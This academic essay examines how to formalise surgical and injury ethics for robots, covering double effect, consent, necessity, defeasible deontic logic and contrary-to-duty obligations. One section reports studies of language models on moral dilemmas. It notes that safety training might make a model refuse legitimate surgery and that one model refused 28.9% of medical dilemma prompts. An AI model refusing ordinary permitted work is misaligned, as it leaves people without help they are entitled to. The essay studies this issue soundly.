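A safer change is to record who bears each harm and who gains each benefit. The rule could then allow a harm as a means only if it benefits the person harmed and leaves that person better off overall. This would permit the appendix operation and forbid the harvest. Lindner and colleagues had already noted that their graphs contain no people and so cannot represent a harmed person who is also compensated. HERA later gained a principle based on Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, described in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018). *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) objects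 that this principle rests on an informal and subjective notion of how an act affects people.

Alternatively, the rule could exempt any harm to which the person has validly consented.

| Case | Original rule | Wound moved off the path | Harm must benefit the same person | Consent exempts the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix operation, patient agrees | Forbids | Permits | Permits | Permits |
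| Appendix operation, patient refuses | Forbids | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
| Appendix operation, patient unconscious | Forbids | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
| Living kidney donation, donor agrees | Forbids | Permits | Forbids | Permits |
| Organs of an unwilling patient for five others | Forbids | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |
| Volunteer asks to die so that his organs can save five | Forbids | Permits | Forbids | Permits |

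None of these rules matches English law in every row. A combination comes close. It permits harm as a means if the person has validly consented to it and it falls short of death, or if she cannot consent and it is in her best interests. But consent and best interests then mostly determine whether a harm is permitted, and double effect covers only side effects. Critics of the doctrine argue similarly that, in its traditional applications, it adds nothing once someone states the specific principle that justifies a harm.

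### What the robot intends

A better account of intention might seem to solve the problem of the donor's death. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates a test by Ward and colleagues for inferring intention from behaviour. Under this test, an agent intends an outcome if it would have had no reason to prefer its action had that outcome been guaranteed anyway.

The test gives sensible answers for surgery. The robot intends the opening in the skin, because it would have no reason to cut if the skin were going to open anyway. It does not intend the soreness, because it would still operate if the patient were going to be sore anyway. But the test also classifies the organ donor's death as unintended, because the robot would still need to take his organs if he were going to die anyway. This is the problem of closeness again, and a designer would need another rule to prevent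 the harvest.

In many formal logics, too much counts as intended. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) examines logics in which an agent who intends one thing must also intend whatever is equivalent to it. If a certain kind of operation always leaves a particular scar, and nothing else leaves that scar, such a logic could imply that a surgeon who intends the operation also intends the scar.

Some current systems do not fully represent intention. Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, built a program that evaluates lies and truthful statements under several moral theories. It treats a statement as dishonest if the speaker does not believe it, without representing an intention to deceive. This shortcut is workable for lies, but surgery has no equally simple one, because a surgeon and an attacker can make the same cut and both know that it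 will hurt.

### Language models and the transplant surgeon

*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for a language model that follows duties regardless of consequences. One article states the doctrine of double effect, forbidding harm intended as a means or an end but potentially permitting harm foreseen as a side effect. Taken literally, this article would forbid a surgical robot from making an incision, because the cut is a harm intended as a means of treatment.

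Models often distinguish the two trolley cases without such an instruction. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), seven of the eight models would pull the lever and one declined to choose. GPT-5 would pull it to minimise harm but would not push a person, which it called direct intentional killing.

Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *CORDA*, tested whether instructions could override this reluctance. They gave ten small and medium-sized models dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five, and told them to prioritise minimising harm to humans. All ten pulled the lever in more than 90% of runs, but nine refused to push the bystander in more than half of their runs. When saving the five meant killing a healthy patient for his organs, most let the five die.

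Singh and colleagues count this as a failure to follow instructions, although a hospital would presumably want a robot to refuse an order to kill a patient. They suspect that safety training has taught the models to avoid anything that resembles direct harm. If so, the refusals are poor evidence that the models apply double effect, and the same training could make a model refuse legitimate surgery. The transplant dilemma cannot show whether a model would do that, because the operation does not benefit the donor. One of the ten models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused to answer 28.9% of the prompts about medical dilemmas.

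## Writing exceptions in defeasible deontic logic

In most of the double-effect cases, the result depended on whether the patient had consented or, if she could not consent, on whether the operation was in her best interests. Before a robot can use these justifications, someone has to write them as exceptions to a ban on cutting people, in a form a computer can apply.

### Why classical logic fails

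Prakken and Sartor (2015), in *Law and Logic*, give the standard definition of permission: a person may do something if and only if they have no obligation to refrain from it. Suppose a robot's rules are "never cut anyone" and "you may make this incision". The first rule creates an obligation not to cut, written O(¬cut), where ¬ means "not". The second gives a permission, P(cut), which means that no such obligation exists. The two contradict each other, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the robot could also derive a duty to remove both of the patient's kidneys.

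Classical logic is *monotonic*, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Telling the robot that the patient has consented therefore does not remove the ban. The robot needs a *nonmonotonic* logic, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion.

A programmer could stay within classical logic by writing every exception into the ban. The legal theorist Carlos Alchourrón recommended this for law in general. If the rule "if A, then B" has an exception C, he argued, lawyers should rewrite it as "if A and not C, then B". A surgical rule might begin "do not cut a patient unless she has consented". But her consent does not count if she lacked capacity or if the surgeon misled her about the nature of the operation. Nor does it count if she later withdrew it, unless she was too sedated to make that decision. Giovanni Sartor, who reviews the debate in a draft book on legal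 reasoning, quotes Thomas Aquinas's observation that the more conditions a rule has, the more ways it can fail.

Sartor himself objects that the rewritten law would be harder to understand and apply, because every rule would have to contain all its exceptions. People also couldn't use it to reach a provisional answer while some facts remained unknown. He accepts that rewriting can suit a small set of norms if someone wants to anticipate every application. It might suit the norms for a robot that performs one operation, but probably not those for a robot that treats, washes and rescues people.

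The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the alternative in his late-1940s essay *The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights*. He wrote that a student who has learned the conditions for a valid contract still has to learn what can follow the word "unless". Hart called such concepts *defeasible*, a term from property law for an interest that ends if certain things happen and otherwise remains intact. He later disavowed the essay, but Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, found that even its critics liked the idea of defeasibility.

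People seem to reason this way without training in logic. In experiments that Sartor describes, most participants concluded that a man who had killed someone deserved punishment for manslaughter. They withdrew the conclusion when they learned that a psychological disorder had left him unable to control his actions.

### Facts, rules and priorities

A *defeasible theory* consists of facts, rules and a *superiority relation*, which lists the rule that wins when two conflict. *Stable Normative Explanations* (Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues, 2023) sets out three kinds of rule.

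| Kind of rule | Symbol | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | → | The conclusion always follows | An amputation is an injury |
| Defeasible | ⇒ | The conclusion follows unless an opposing rule prevents it | A patient who signed the form has consented |
| Defeater | ⇝ | Blocks a conclusion without proving the opposite | Heavy sedation casts doubt on a patient's consent |

*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) adds conclusions about obligation and permission to defeasible logic. A rule with the arrow ⇒O creates an obligation, and one with ⇒P creates a permission. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something. It can still hold after the robot has broken it, and the symbol ⊗ marks the duties that then arise.

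To prove that it may cut, the robot goes through three steps:

1. Find a rule that permits cutting and whose conditions all hold.
2. List the attackers, which are the rules that create a duty not to cut.
3. Check that each attacker either has a condition that does not hold, or loses to a stronger applicable rule in favour of cutting.

If even one attacking rule is left undefeated, the proof fails. The proof of a ban works the same way with the sides reversed, except that only a stronger obligation can overcome a permission or a defeater. A permission or ban can also enter the theory directly as a fact, as a court order might.

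Permissions do not conflict with each other, so a surgeon can be permitted both to operate and not to operate. Governatori and colleagues prove that no act can be both obligatory and forbidden, as long as the facts are consistent and the priorities among rules are not circular. They also show that computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the theory, which matters for a machine that has to decide quickly.

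### Four patients

The law of consent and necessity reduces, very roughly, to four rules.

| Name | Conditions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | None | Do not cut |
| Consent | The patient has validly consented, and the operation is proper treatment | You may cut |
| Necessity | The patient lacks capacity, the operation is in her best interests, and it cannot wait | You may cut |
| Refusal | The patient refused this operation while she had capacity | Do not cut |

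Consent and Necessity each outrank the Ban, and Refusal outranks both of them.

When a patient has consented to proper treatment, the Consent rule applies. Two rules conflict with it, the Ban and Refusal. The Ban applies to everyone, but Consent outranks it. Refusal does not apply, because the facts contain no refusal. Neither rule defeats Consent, so the robot may cut.

An unconscious patient who needs an urgent operation has not consented, so the Consent rule does not apply. The Necessity rule applies and outranks the Ban, so the robot may cut her too if the facts contain no refusal.

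Now suppose the unconscious patient is known to have refused this operation in advance. Necessity still applies, but so does Refusal, which outranks it, so the permission fails. The robot can also prove the ban, because Necessity is the only applicable rule against it.

The last patient signed a form, then changed her mind and told a nurse, who typed "patient has withdrawn" into the record. The hospital's software still treats the form as valid consent. None of the four rules mentions withdrawal, so the Consent rule applies, the Refusal rule does not, and the robot wrongly concludes that it may cut.

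| Patient | Correct answer | A mistake in the rules | What the robot then concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consents | May cut | Nobody ranked Consent above the Ban | Neither a permission nor a ban |
| Unconscious | May cut | There is no Necessity rule | A ban, so she goes untreated |
| Unconscious, refused in advance | Must not cut | Necessity outranks Refusal | A permission |
| Unconscious, refused in advance | Must not cut | Nobody ranked Refusal against Necessity | Neither a permission nor a ban |
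| Withdrew, but the form is on file | Must not cut | No rule covers withdrawal | A permission |

The error about the form comes from a sensible assumption. Sartor lists *temporal persistence* among the common patterns of defeasible reasoning: if something was true earlier, it is presumably still true, unless there is reason to think it has changed. Consent does generally last until the patient withdraws it. The programmer can express this with two ordinary defeasible rules:

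- signed form ⇒ consent
- withdrawn ⇒ ¬consent

If the withdrawal rule outranks the form rule, the robot can no longer prove consent and the Ban stands. Forgetting to rank them would have the same result here, because the conflict would be unresolved and the Consent rule applies only if the robot can prove consent.

This repair still needs a rule that treats a withdrawal of consent made with capacity as a refusal. Without one, if the patient withdraws her consent and then loses consciousness, the robot can derive only that she has not consented, so Necessity could permit the operation she had just turned down.

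In larger rule bases, an action may face several bans that no single permission overcomes. Suppose the hospital adds a ban on operating on patients who have just eaten, and a stronger permission to do so if the operation is urgent. A patient who has just eaten consents to an urgent operation. Her consent overcomes only the general ban, and the urgency overcomes only the ban about food. Governatori and Maher (2017), in *Annotated Defeasible Logic*, distinguish logics with *team defeat*, in which the two permissions can succeed together, from logics in which a single rule must defeat every opposing rule. Team defeat correctly permits this operation, but it would not permit an urgent operation on a capable patient who had not consented, because nothing would overcome the general ban.

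### When the rules are silent

In two rows of the table of mistakes, the robot can prove neither a permission nor a ban. Whether it then acts depends on which kind of permission it requires. A *strong permission* comes from an explicit rule that allows the act. A *weak permission* exists whenever the robot cannot prove a ban.

Governatori and colleagues illustrate weak permission with rules for a park. One rule forbids vehicles from entering, another requires them to enter in an emergency, and nobody has ranked the two. In an emergency, the logic can prove neither an obligation to enter nor an obligation to stay out, so the driver has a weak permission to do either.

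A robot that needed only a weak permission to cut people would operate on the unconscious patient who had refused if a programmer had left out a priority. If it needed a strong permission, it would stop. It would also stop for the consenting patient if nobody had ranked her consent above the Ban, but a person can usually correct that mistake before the delay does much damage. Weak permission is enough for most of what a robot does, such as rolling down an empty corridor, because nobody could write an explicit permission for every harmless movement.

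Defeasible logic is *sceptical*, because it draws no conclusion from an unresolved conflict. In *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, Piazza and Sabatini (2025) instead propose a *credulous* system, which accepts any conclusion that belongs to at least one consistent way of applying the norms. They argue that a sceptical reasoner would discard viable obligations too early. That may be right for an agent choosing between two errands, but if nobody had settled the conflict between Refusal and Necessity, a credulous robot could act on the permission to cut, because one consistent way of applying the rules would include it.

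Writing an exception as an obligation causes a different error. Governatori and colleagues consider a ban on U-turns at traffic lights, with an exception where a sign permits them. If a programmer makes the exception an obligation that overrides the ban, every driver who sees the sign has a duty to make a U-turn. In surgery, the same mistake would create a duty to operate whenever a patient consented.

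### Three ways to write an exception

The four rules treat consent as an explicit permission that outranks the Ban. A programmer could instead make the absence of consent a condition of the Ban, or write a separate rule that switches the Ban off. All three encodings let the robot operate on a patient who has clearly consented, if a weak permission is enough. They differ when the hospital's records are down and nobody knows whether the patient consented.

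| Encoding | Rules | She has consented | Nobody knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition in the ban | If she has not consented, do not cut | Weak permission | Weak permission |
| Blocking rule | Do not cut. If she has consented, the ban does not apply | Weak permission | Ban |
| Outranking permission | Do not cut. If she has consented, you may, and this outranks the ban | Strong permission | Ban |

Verheij, Hage and Lodder, in *Logical tools for legal argument*, identify the problem with writing a ban so that it applies only to unjustified acts. If it is unclear whether an act was justified, nobody can establish that it was unjustified, so the ban does not apply. In surgery, a patient whose records were missing would lose the ban's protection.

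The usual repair is to change the condition from "she has not consented" to "nobody has shown that she consented". The ban then holds when the records are down. Prakken and Sartor use a special symbol for this, and programmers call it *negation as failure*, because the computer treats a statement as false if it fails to prove it. Prakken and Sartor warn against using it where the law requires proof of a negative fact. For example, where benefit rules treat single and married people differently, a lack of proof that a claimant is married does not establish that she is single.

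The four rules apply the same default to refusals, treating a refusal that nobody has entered as if it did not exist. That is reasonable at a roadside, where there is no time to search for one. For a hospital with an hour to spare, the programmer could make the Necessity rule also require that someone has looked for an advance refusal.

The blocking rule and the outranking permission give different results if there is more than one ban. Verheij and colleagues point out that an owner's consent can switch off the rule against damaging his property while the act still breaches another duty. Suppose the hospital adds a ban on using a recalled instrument but forgets to rank it. With the blocking rule, consent switches off only the general ban, so the new one still holds. With the outranking permission, Consent also attacks the new ban. Neither outranks the other, so the robot can no longer prove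 that it must put the instrument down.

Prakken and Sartor note that explicit permissions in law usually defeat existing obligations and prevent future ones. This protects citizens whose freedom a later official might restrict, but it is dangerous in software that many people maintain. For consent, the blocking rule is safer and closer to waiving a right, because it lifts only one ban. A robot that requires a strong permission would then need a separate rule to grant one after checking every other ban.

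### The burning house

Necessity works differently from consent. In *Defeasible argumentation*, the logician Bart Verheij imagines two students discussing Peter, who has broken a window of Ellen's house. The first student argues that Peter owes Ellen the price of a window, because breaking it was a tort (a civil wrong) and people must pay for the damage their torts cause. The second replies that the house was on fire and Peter wanted to save Ellen's child. He acted under *force majeure*, a legal justification that here covers necessity, so he committed no tort. The first student accepts this and withdraws the conclusion.

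The reply attacks only the step from the broken window to the tort, not the claims that Peter broke the window and that people must pay for their torts. A further argument could attack the reply. If Peter knew that the child was already safe in the garden, he had no need to break the window, and the original argument would succeed again. Logicians call this *reinstatement*. Sartor states the general rule that an argument stands if and only if no argument that defeats it stands.

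*Defeasible argumentation* concludes that there is no ground for Peter to pay, but this follows only if the law provides no ground other than tort. *Vincent* made a shipowner pay for damage that his crew had been right to cause. Under a similar rule, Peter might still owe Ellen money if the claim in tort were defeated.

Verheij and colleagues use a similar case, in which a rescuer breaks down a door during a fire, to separate justifications that lawyers often group together. Permission to destroy someone's property blocks the ban on destroying it but gives no reason to do so, which leaves no conflicting reasons to weigh. In the fire, a duty to save a life conflicts with a duty not to break the door, and someone has to decide which is more important.

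A programmer following this analysis would write consent as a blocking rule and necessity as a competing reason with its own priority. The four rules are cruder because they give both justifications the same form. The weighing for necessity happens before anyone tells the robot that the operation is in the patient's best interests and cannot wait.

### Who has to prove it

Whoever relies on a rule generally has to establish its conditions. In Dutch tort law, as Verheij and colleagues explain, the claimant must prove that the defendant did something of a kind the law treats as unlawful, such as violating a right. The defendant must then prove any justification. The blocking rule and the outranking permission both follow this pattern, because they require the person who made the cut to prove consent. If the absence of consent is instead a condition of the ban, the person who complains must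 prove that there was no consent.

English criminal law also puts the burden there. In *Hobday*, the prosecution had to disprove consent. The best encoding therefore depends on who is applying the rule and why. A court that doubts whether a patient consented should acquit the surgeon, but a surgical robot programmed with the same rule would operate when consent was in doubt, when it should wait.

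Rules can also require different strengths of proof. Governatori and Maher describe someone who injures another person and claims self-defence. The defendant's superior strength suggests that the injury was unjustified, while a threat from the victim suggests that it was justified, and nobody can establish whether the threat was real. In a civil case, a credible argument that the injury was unjustified is enough for liability. In a criminal case, that argument must outweigh the opposing one, which it doesn't. Governatori and Maher therefore attach a standard of proof to each condition in a rule. A designer could use the same method to make a robot require strong proof of consent but stop at any credible evidence of refusal.

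Another choice is how to treat doubt about the facts behind a rule. Suppose one nurse reports that a patient withdrew her consent, an equally reliable nurse reports that she did not, and her signed form is on file. In defeasible logics that *block* ambiguity, neither report prevails, so the withdrawal remains unproven and the robot disregards it. The form then proves consent, and the robot may cut. In logics that *propagate* ambiguity, the doubt about the withdrawal carries over to the consent and then to the permission, so the robot cannot prove that it may cut. Governatori and Maher argue that propagation better represents proof beyond reasonable doubt, and it is safer for this patient.

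Di Florio and colleagues offer a way to find out which missing facts matter. They call an explanation *stable* if no further fact could overturn it. In their example, a business's credit licence permits it to lend money, but insolvency would lead to a ban that outranks the licence. The explanation based on the licence is therefore unstable, while the one based on insolvency is stable. Under the four surgical rules, a ban based on a capable refusal is stable because nothing outranks it. Both permissions are unstable because such a refusal would overturn either one. Before cutting, a robot could list the facts that would overturn its permission and have someone check them. This is easy with a few rules, but Di Florio and colleagues show that testing stability is *co-NP-complete*, which means that no known method is fast in every case for large theories.

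### Where priorities come from

An old legal principle says that the more specific rule prevails. It gives the right answer for the Ban, which has no conditions and so loses to Consent and Necessity. But it cannot settle the most important priority in the rule base, the one between Refusal and Necessity. Refusal depends on an earlier refusal, and Necessity depends on incapacity, best interests and urgency, so neither is a special case of the other.

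A programmer could make Refusal more specific by adding all the conditions of Necessity to it. Someone who disagreed could then write an even more specific rule that allows surgery if the patient refused but would otherwise die. If specificity decides which rule prevails, whoever writes the longer rule wins. Specificity works best when one careful author has written both the general rule and its exceptions.

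Other legal principles favour the more recent rule or the one from the higher authority, and these can conflict with specificity. Suppose an old hospital rule allows a robot to finish closing a wound if a sedated patient objects, and a newer, general rule makes every robot stop at any objection. The robot should stop if the more recent rule takes priority, but may finish closing the wound if the more specific one does. To handle such conflicts, Prakken and Sartor developed logics in which priorities between rules are themselves conclusions open to argument.

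Decided cases offer a firmer basis for ranking rules. Prakken and Sartor turn the factors on each side of a case into a rule and rank the winning side's rule above the other. In *St. George's*, the patient's refusal, made with capacity, prevailed over the danger to her life and her unborn child's. A later patient who refuses with capacity when only her own life is at risk has at least as strong a case, so the method gives her the same result. The method does not settle the case of a patient whose capacity is in doubt, because she may lack the factor that decided the earlier case.

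A critic could object that all this hides the moral judgement. "Refusal outranks Necessity" determines whether doctors must let a person die because of her own decision, but it contains no reasons. The objection is strongest when circumstances change. On Hage and Verheij's account, which Prakken and Sartor summarise, a rule records the result of weighing certain reasons and replaces those reasons. If a council bans vehicles from a park after weighing peace and quiet against traffic congestion, drivers cannot then cite congestion as a reason to enter. But if a visitor has a heart attack, the ban does not settle whether an ambulance may enter, because nobody has weighed that emergency against the ban.

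An advance refusal can become outdated in a similar way. A woman may have refused an operation that was dangerous ten years ago but is now routine. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, her refusal does not apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that she did not anticipate the change and that it would have affected her decision. A robot with a fixed priority would still obey the refusal.

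Arguable priorities partly answer the objection, because they let a programmer state the reasons for each priority. Sartor's example is a woman who can save a man's life only by lying to the armed visitor who wants to kill him. One argument concludes that lying is forbidden, another that she should lie because of the good result, and a third that the second takes priority over the first because a life is at stake. Someone who thinks that moral rules always outrank good consequences can replace the third argument and get the opposite answer. The logic shows that the disagreement is about the third argument, but it cannot determine which ranking is right.

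Much of the moral judgement is made outside the priorities between rules. The robot receives "proper treatment", "best interests" and "cannot wait" as facts, and the same conclusion would follow even if a manager had entered them to clear a waiting list. Anyone who reads the rules can see that Refusal outranks Necessity and object to that ranking, but to challenge a finding of best interests, a patient's family would also need to know who made it and why.

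## Contrary-to-duty obligations: what is owed once someone has been injured

A robot that has cut someone without permission still ought to stop, treat the wound and report what happened. The four surgical rules determine only whether a robot may cut a patient, so they do not cover these duties. Logicians call such duties *contrary-to-duty obligations*, because they arise only when somebody has broken another duty.

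When a patient's consent creates an exception to the ban on cutting her, nobody who cuts her within that consent breaks a duty. A contrary-to-duty obligation arises only if the robot has broken the ban. The robot has to deal with the wound either way, and logicians have found it surprisingly hard to write rules that distinguish the two cases.

### Chisholm's four sentences

The textbook system, *standard deontic logic*, fails on very simple examples. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, define it by adding three principles to ordinary logic:

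- D: O(p) → ¬O(¬p). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- K: O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)). If it ought to be that p implies q, and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory too.
- NEC: every logical truth is obligatory.

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published four sentences that this system cannot handle. Here they are, rewritten for a robot that has no justification for injuring a patient.

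| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| The robot ought not to injure her | O(¬injure) |
| It ought to be that if the robot does not injure her, it does not report an injury | O(¬injure → ¬report) |
| If the robot injures her, it ought to report an injury | injure → O(report) |
| The robot injures her | injure |

The ban on injury and the rule against false reports together imply O(¬report), by K. The injury and the duty to report injuries imply O(report). D rules out having both obligations, so the sentences contradict each other, although a nurse would find nothing odd in them.

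Writing both conditional sentences in the same form does not help. If the duty to report is written as O(injure → report), it follows from the ban on injury alone, because a robot that injures nobody automatically satisfies "if it injures her, it reports". The ban would also imply O(injure → conceal) for the same reason. If the rule against false reports is written as ¬injure → O(¬report), it follows from the fact of the injury and adds nothing, because classical logic counts an "if" statement with a false condition as true.

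### Injuring gently

James Forrester's paradox, published in 1984, derives a duty to do a forbidden act. In his example, murder is forbidden, but anyone who murders ought to do it gently. Suppose a care robot must not injure a resident, but if it does, it ought to injure him gently. If the robot then grips his arm for no good reason and bruises it, the same reasoning leads to the conclusion that it ought to injure him.

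1. The robot is injuring him, so it ought to injure him gently: O(gentle).
2. Injuring someone gently is a way of injuring him, so "gentle → injure" is always true, and NEC gives O(gentle → injure).
3. K then gives O(injure).

The robot now has a duty to injure the resident, which contradicts the ban on causing injury. Yet the advice to be gentle was sensible, since a robot that has wrongly started to grip someone should at least not squeeze harder.

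A duty to treat a victim can imply a duty to injure her. Suppose it ought to be that the robot treats the woman it has injured. That can't happen unless it has injured her, so if whatever a duty requires is also a duty, the robot has a duty to injure her. Philosophers call this the *Good Samaritan paradox*. Gupta and colleagues suggest making the duty conditional, so that if the robot has injured her, it ought to treat her. Piazza and Sabatini instead attach a list of forbidden conclusions to the duty, but a programmer then has to foresee each absurd conclusion.

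### Dating the duties or dropping them

One solution is to give every duty a time. The duty not to injure the patient at 10:00 ends at 10:00 and the duty to report begins afterwards, so the two never conflict. This works for the duties to treat and report an injury, but not for the duty to be gentle, which applies during the injury itself, when the duty not to injure still holds.

Gupta and colleagues cite another case that dates cannot solve, about dogs and warning signs. In a hospital version, a ward ought not to contain a robot arm able to crush fingers. If the ward has no such arm, it ought to have no warning sign, but if it has the arm, it ought to have a sign. While the arm remains, the hospital has a duty to remove it and, at the same time, a duty to display the sign.

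One way to handle contrary-to-duty obligations is to drop a duty once someone has broken it. This can be done with answer set programming, in which a program searches for combinations of facts that satisfy a set of constraints. The constraint "do not injure" stops applying if the robot has injured someone, so nothing contradicts the duty to report the injury.

The method is simple and runs on existing software, but it has drawbacks for injuries. In the programmed version of Forrester's example, the duty to be gentle is a fixed constraint. If a robot injured someone roughly, no combination of facts would satisfy the program, and it would give no guidance. A programmer could make that duty droppable too, but the programs would still treat exceptions and violations alike. In one example, the ban on eating with one's fingers lapses because the meal is asparagus, which is an exception. In another,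 a man's duty to help his neighbours lapses because he does not go, which is a violation. Both rules have the same form, so a lawful incision and an assault would look alike unless the programmer labelled them separately.

### Ranking the outcomes

Around 1970 the philosophers Bengt Hansson and David Lewis developed a different account of conditional duties. They wrote O(B/A) for "B is obligatory given A", which holds if B is true in the best of the situations where A is true. The best situations overall contain no injury. Among situations with an injury, the best are those in which the robot was gentle, treated the person and reported the injury. So O(¬injure) and O(gentle/injure) can both be true, because each concerns the best of a different set of situations. Forrester's argument now yields only O(injure/injure), which is trivially true because the best situations with an injury contain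 an injury.

This approach solves the paradoxes but handles exceptions badly. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, discusses a problem raised by the philosopher John Horty. Suppose a physiotherapy robot has two rules: it must not stretch a knee until it hurts, but if the therapist has prescribed a deep stretch, it must do so. The best situations overall contain no painful stretch, but the best situations with a prescription do. So none of the best situations overall includes a prescription, and the logic implies that the therapist ought not to prescribe deep stretches. Parent calls this the *fallacy of the prohibited exception*.

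An earlier method by James Delgrande avoids the fallacy only because the general duty disappears once the rules contain an exception to it, so nobody could then check whether the robot had complied with that duty. The plain ranking also doesn't let anyone infer "do not injure patients on Tuesdays" from "do not injure patients".

Parent restores such inferences by default and ranks situations twice, by how good they are and by how normal they are. The logic tests a duty only in the most normal situations, so the ban on painful stretches survives as long as prescriptions count as unusual. A specific duty overrides a general one if three conditions hold:

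- nobody could fulfil both duties
- the specific duty applies in narrower circumstances
- someone in those circumstances could still fulfil the general duty.

The last condition separates exceptions from contrary-to-duty obligations. When a therapist prescribes a deep stretch, the robot could still leave the knee alone, so the prescription creates an exception to the ban on injury. A robot that is injuring someone cannot also refrain from injuring him, so the obligation to "injure gently" does not override the ban, and the injury remains a violation.

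The drawback is that someone has to supply rules about what is normal as well as what is obligatory. Parent's guarantee that an overridden duty survives relies on a rule that the overriding circumstances are abnormal, which would be false in a physiotherapy clinic, where prescriptions are routine.

### Carmo and Jones's logic

José Carmo and Andrew Jones's logic, which they have revised several times since 1997, separates what someone ought ideally to do from what they ought to do given what can no longer be changed. Ideally, the robot does not injure the patient and files no injury report. Once the injury can no longer be avoided, the robot's actual duty is to report it. These duties don't contradict each other because each depends on a *context*, the set of outcomes that are still possible.

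Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, derives an absurd result from three of their axioms:

- Whether something is obligatory in a context depends only on the outcomes possible there.
- A duty that holds in one context also holds in any narrower context where someone can still fulfil it.
- A duty that holds in each of two contexts also holds in the context that combines them.

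Kjos-Hanssen's example is about exam grades, but the argument applies equally to injuries. A robot is about to collide with someone, and the possible outcomes are no injury, a bruise, a broken arm and death. We assume that if the outcome will be either no injury or a bruise, it ought to be no injury, and that if it will be either a broken arm or death, it ought to be a broken arm.

1. "No injury or a broken arm" is obligatory in both of these contexts, because each context contains just one of those outcomes, and it is the obligatory one.
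2. It is therefore obligatory when all four outcomes are possible.
3. The robot then gets too close to avoid injuring the person. "No injury or a broken arm" is still obligatory, because a broken arm is still possible.
4. Since some injury is now certain, a broken arm is obligatory.

The robot has a duty to break the person's arm even though it could merely bruise the arm. Kjos-Hanssen calls this a limited form of *deontic explosion*.

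The strongest version of the 1997 system is worse, because four of its five axioms imply that once someone breaks a duty, everything still possible becomes obligatory. A robot that had injured a patient would have a duty to treat her and a duty to abandon her. The remaining axiom combines these into a single duty to do both, but the system allows no impossible duties. The full system can therefore forbid at most one outcome, so it cannot forbid bruises, fractures and deaths separately. Kjos-Hanssen verified the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

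The paper also describes a simple model with one main duty and one fallback duty, such as "do not injure" and "if you injure, treat". The model satisfies five of the seven axioms that Carmo and Jones proposed. It does not satisfy the axiom about combined contexts, which the argument about the broken arm needs. Designers could probably manage without that axiom, but they would have to state the duties for wider situations separately.

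### A light hold: exception or violation?

A robot's log may show that it held a resident's arm lightly. Whether this was a violation depends on the reason for the hold.

1. Do not hold the resident's arm.
2. If he has an infected sore that needs cleaning, hold his arm lightly.
3. If you hold his arm, hold it lightly.
4. The robot is holding his arm lightly.

These sentences adapt an example about a cottage, a cliff and a white fence from *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (van der Torre and Tan, 2013). If the man has a sore, the rule about sores *cancels* the ban, and the robot has broken no duty. If he has no sore, the rule about holding lightly only *overshadows* the ban, which remains in force, so the robot has broken it.

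Both conditional rules are more specific than the ban, and both call for a light hold. A program that always applied the more specific rule would treat every light hold as an exception to the ban. It would record no violation, and the robot could justify any hold by keeping it light. Van der Torre and Tan therefore count a breach of a duty as a violation unless a more specific duty overrides that duty. They take their reason from law, where offenders should have as few chances as possible to pass off a crime as an exceptional case.

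Applying this principle means comparing what happened with the better options that the robot has already ruled out, while keeping fixed whatever it could not control. The hold is a violation if the man has no sore, because leaving his arm alone would have been better, but not if he has one, because leaving it alone would have been worse. The comparison assumes that the robot did not control whether he had a sore. A care home should not be able to create its own exception by leaving him unwashed until a sore develops.

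Their method is slow, because it has to consider the rules in every possible order. Ten rules already have 3,628,800 orders.

Piazza and Sabatini distinguish exceptions from contrary-to-duty obligations within each proof. Every step lists conditions that must hold and statements that must not. A programmer writes an exception by adding the sore to the facts that block the ban, and writes a contrary-to-duty obligation by requiring every duty to be consistent with the known facts. Once the robot is holding the man's arm for no reason, it can derive the duty to hold it lightly, but it can derive the ban only by setting that fact aside. In Chisholm's case, one can likewise derive each duty separately but not both together.

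Penalties need different settings. In another of Piazza and Sabatini's examples, a driver who double-parks owes a fine only if the ban on double-parking is in force, so the ban must still apply after the driver breaks it. They therefore leave out the consistency check for that ban. A duty to report wrongful injuries would need the same treatment. Their method also requires programmers to compare duties in pairs to find exceptions, which would mean 4,950 comparisons for 100 duties.

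### Adding a repair duty to the rules

Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo devised the *compensation operator* ⊗, which links a duty to what is owed if that duty is breached. The rule x ⇒O a ⊗ b means that if x holds, a is obligatory, and if someone fails to do a, b becomes obligatory. Governatori and colleagues apply it to an Australian law that forbids unlicensed credit activities and sets the penalty in the same section. A licence creates a permission that overrides the whole rule, so a licensed lender owes no penalty.

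The injury rules can follow the same pattern:

Ban: ⇒O ¬injure ⊗ treat and report

When "injure" replaces "cut", Consent and Necessity still outrank the Ban, and Refusal outranks both Consent and Necessity. The robot can derive the duty to treat and report only if it has broken a duty not to injure and can prove that it had that duty.

| Case | Can the robot prove a duty not to injure? | Did it injure her? | Does the Ban require it to treat and report? |
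|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised cut | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incision with consent | No, because Consent defeats the Ban | Yes | No |
| Emergency operation on an unconscious patient | No, because Necessity defeats the Ban | Yes | No |
| The robot leaves her alone | Yes | No | No |

When Consent or Necessity defeats the Ban, the robot cannot prove a duty not to injure her, so the rest of the chain does not apply. Governatori and colleagues prove more generally that there is no obligation to refrain from a strongly permitted act.

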